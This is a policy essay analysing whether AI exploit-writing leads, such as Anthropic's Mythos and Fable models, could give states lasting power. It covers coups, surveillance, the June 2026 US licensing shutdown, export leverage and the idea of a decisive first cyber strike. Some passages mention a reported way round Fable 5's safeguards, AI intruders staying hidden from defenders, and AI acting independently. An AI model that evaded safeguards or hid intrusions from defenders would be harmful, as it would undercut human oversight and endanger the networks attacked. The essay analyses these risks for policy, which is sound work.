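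The weakest step in the argument about coups is the one from disruption to control. Plotters who shut down the telephone network still need people to obey them afterward. Hacked weapons could replace some of those people, but only in a country whose armed forces already depend on fully autonomous weapons. No public case shows AI doing this, so the argument remains conjecture.

Domestic surveillance is a less speculative route to lasting power, but it also depends less on a cyber lead. A government can often get telephone records and messages through the courts or from companies, without any zero-days. It used to lack the staff to read everything, but ordinary language models can do much of that work.

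Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons shows that a developer can refuse such uses of its models, but that refusal offers limited protection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label would bar companies that want to work with the military from doing business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic sued. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reports that the company won a court order blocking a government ban on its technology. But a company's refusal protects people only if the government can't get a similar model elsewhere, and the government could turn to another developer or an open-weight model.

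### The June 2026 shutdown

A state can also gain influence by deciding who may use the best model to defend themselves. For this to work, other countries must need the model, lack a good substitute, and find it easier to make concessions than to develop one. The United States tested part of this approach in June 2026, apparently without planning to.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users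 Despite US Shutdown Order*. It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government was worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), officials were also reportedly concerned that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. That would be a much better reason for alarm, but the government hasn't published evidence for it.

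The restrictions did not cover the older Mythos Preview, yet some organisations lost that too. The American companies Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing but then learned that it would not get the model. Constantin (2026) concludes in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept access.

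Anthropic then negotiated with the government every day for two weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted partners, reportedly more than 100 American institutions, to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 returned on 30 June, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), but Woodward and Rogoyski date its return abroad to 1 July and say it came back with tighter safeguards.

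Compliance Week notes that President Trump's order of 2 June did not authorise compulsory licences. The Commerce Department relied on older export law, used in a new way. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered this authority plausible but the facts unclear. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, S&P Global reports.

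### What the shutdown won

The public record shows the government gaining influence over Anthropic. In the letter restoring access, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. CFR's *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that the government, not the companies, will now decide which models are too dangerous.

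There is no similar evidence that a foreign government has made a concession. The nearest case is the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a wider AI partnership. That deal involved chips and a huge data centre campus, which are much harder to replace than access to one model.

Woodward and Rogoyski nevertheless think that countries without a frontier developer are dangerously exposed. A supplier's government can cut them off within days and restore access only to those it favours. Attackers can use open-weight models or abuse ordinary accounts on closed ones. A country could therefore be attacked with nearly the best AI while being unable to defend itself with the best. Britain, for example, has a large cyber agency and is spending heavily on computing, but the shutdown affected its users like everyone else's.

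Woodward and Rogoyski also answer the objection that such controls always fail eventually. The United States failed to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad in the 1990s, and Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading either. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even controls that eventually fail can harm a country for months or years. They are right, but the harm depends on how much worse the country's substitute is. Woodward and Rogoyski also say a country with little money would almost certainly gain more from fixing basic security mistakes than from training a model.

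The main weakness of this route to power is that substitutes exist. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS, which the United States could deny to others in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own satellite systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The comparison suggests that countries will pay a lot to escape dependence, even on an ally. But the satellite systems took many years to build, while within about five months an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at writing some exploits. After the shutdown, President Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects some countries to turn to Chinese AI instead.

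That would not free them entirely, since China could restrict future models too. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend using two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and keeping a copy of an open-weight model on domestic computers. They estimate that suitable computers would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A country would then still have a model in an emergency, though a worse one.

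A supplier also can't easily withhold the main benefit of defensive AI, because customers in excluded countries can install the same patches as everyone else. Those patches don't help software made and used mainly in those countries. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that China may come to see its push for homegrown software as a weakness, and proposes offering China tightly controlled access to Mythos in return for restraint. The offer would be worth most before China had an equal model, so it too would lose its value when the lead ended.

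### Could a short lead be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The most direct argument that AI hacking could provide one is in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Mitre, a vice president at RAND, asked what the government would do if a company could suddenly produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people.

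The first of his five problems is that AGI might create a "wonder weapon". His example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it enables a "splendid first cyber strike". In nuclear strategy, a splendid first strike leaves the enemy unable to retaliate effectively. The other problems are a general shift in military power, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI that acts independently, and instability caused by the race itself.

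AI could overcome much of the older pessimism about cyber power, which is based on operations by small teams of skilled people. Sandworm needed 19 months to prepare its first power cut, far longer than a five-month lead, but an AI that did the same work in two months could start and finish within that lead. It could also work on hundreds of targets at once, at a cost even a small state could afford. Woodward and Rogoyski say skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that AI is removing that limit.

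Running more operations helps an attacker who needs only one success, but it also raises the chance of discovery. Suppose each operation independently has a 5% chance of producing a useful effect and a 2% chance of being discovered. Ten operations give a 40% chance that at least one works and an 18% chance that defenders discover at least one. With a hundred, these chances rise to over 99% and about 87%. Real operations that share a model and tools would not be independent, so the discovery of one could expose many of the others.

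A decisive strike is much harder because nearly every attack has to succeed. If an attacker must disable at least 90 of 100 targets and has an 80% chance with each, the strike has only about a 0.6% chance of success. At 95% per target, that rises to about 99%. The argument for a decisive strike therefore depends on very high reliability against real defences. The better version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network attack in six of ten attempts, with no active defenders.

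The attacker would also have to exploit its success quickly. Mosk cites a finding that after someone detects an attack through a previously unknown flaw, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of nine days and an average of 34. That may be long enough to support an invasion, but not to govern a country by hacking it.

The premises differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| Premise | Best public evidence | Status |
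|---|---|---|
| AI makes exploits much faster and cheaper to write | Tests on hundreds of known flaws | Good evidence |
| One group can attack many targets at once | GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations, but few intrusions succeeded | Some evidence |
| AI intruders can stay hidden | Volt Typhoon did so for years with human hackers, while British tests found AI models fairly easy to detect | Mostly conjecture |
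| A cyber strike can prevent retaliation | None | Conjecture |
| The victim can't recover before the attacker makes its gains permanent | None, and Ukraine restored power within hours | Conjecture |

Mitre urged the government to experiment with AI and look for ways to build a wonder weapon. He did not claim that one was coming, and his advice suggests that he did not think anyone had yet found a reliable way to build one. His argument also concerns AGI, which would help with weapons, planning and manufacturing as well as hacking. A model's lead of a few months in writing exploits does not show that its owner has those other advantages.

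### One lead or a series of leads

A country that repeatedly gets the best model first could gain much more than one that leads once, but only if the results of each lead last until the next. Suppose an attacker plants hidden access in 100 networks during each lead, and a new lead begins every year. The table shows how much access is left five years after the first lead began, depending on how long defenders take to remove half of it.

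| Time to lose half the access | After a single lead | After five yearly leads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 7 |
| 1 year | 3 | 97 |
| 3 years | 31 | 264 |

Even after five leads, the attacker has almost no access left if defenders remove it quickly, but access accumulates if they remove it slowly. The numbers are invented, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows which row is closest to the truth. Public cases can't settle this, because they include only the intruders that someone eventually caught.

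Winning every round is difficult too. A developer with an 80% chance of winning each new round has only a 33% chance of winning five in a row. If it lost one round, it could lose much of its hidden access, because the rival's defenders would then have the better model for finding intruders.

A government has a better chance of holding a series of leads than any single company. Anthropic's lead at writing exploits was narrow in August, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within two percentage points of Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, but both companies are American. If developers gave the US government the full 30-day preview under the 2 June order for six models a year, agencies would have early access for up to 180 days. Each preview would matter only if the new model was clearly better than what rivals already had.

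Repeated leads also strengthen a supplier's hold on other countries, because a country that catches up with April's model must still return to the supplier for June's. But coercing those countries weakens the hold. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion drives countries to look for alternatives, and that repeated coercion speeds this up. A supplier that never cuts anyone off may therefore keep its influence the longest, although it will get few concessions.
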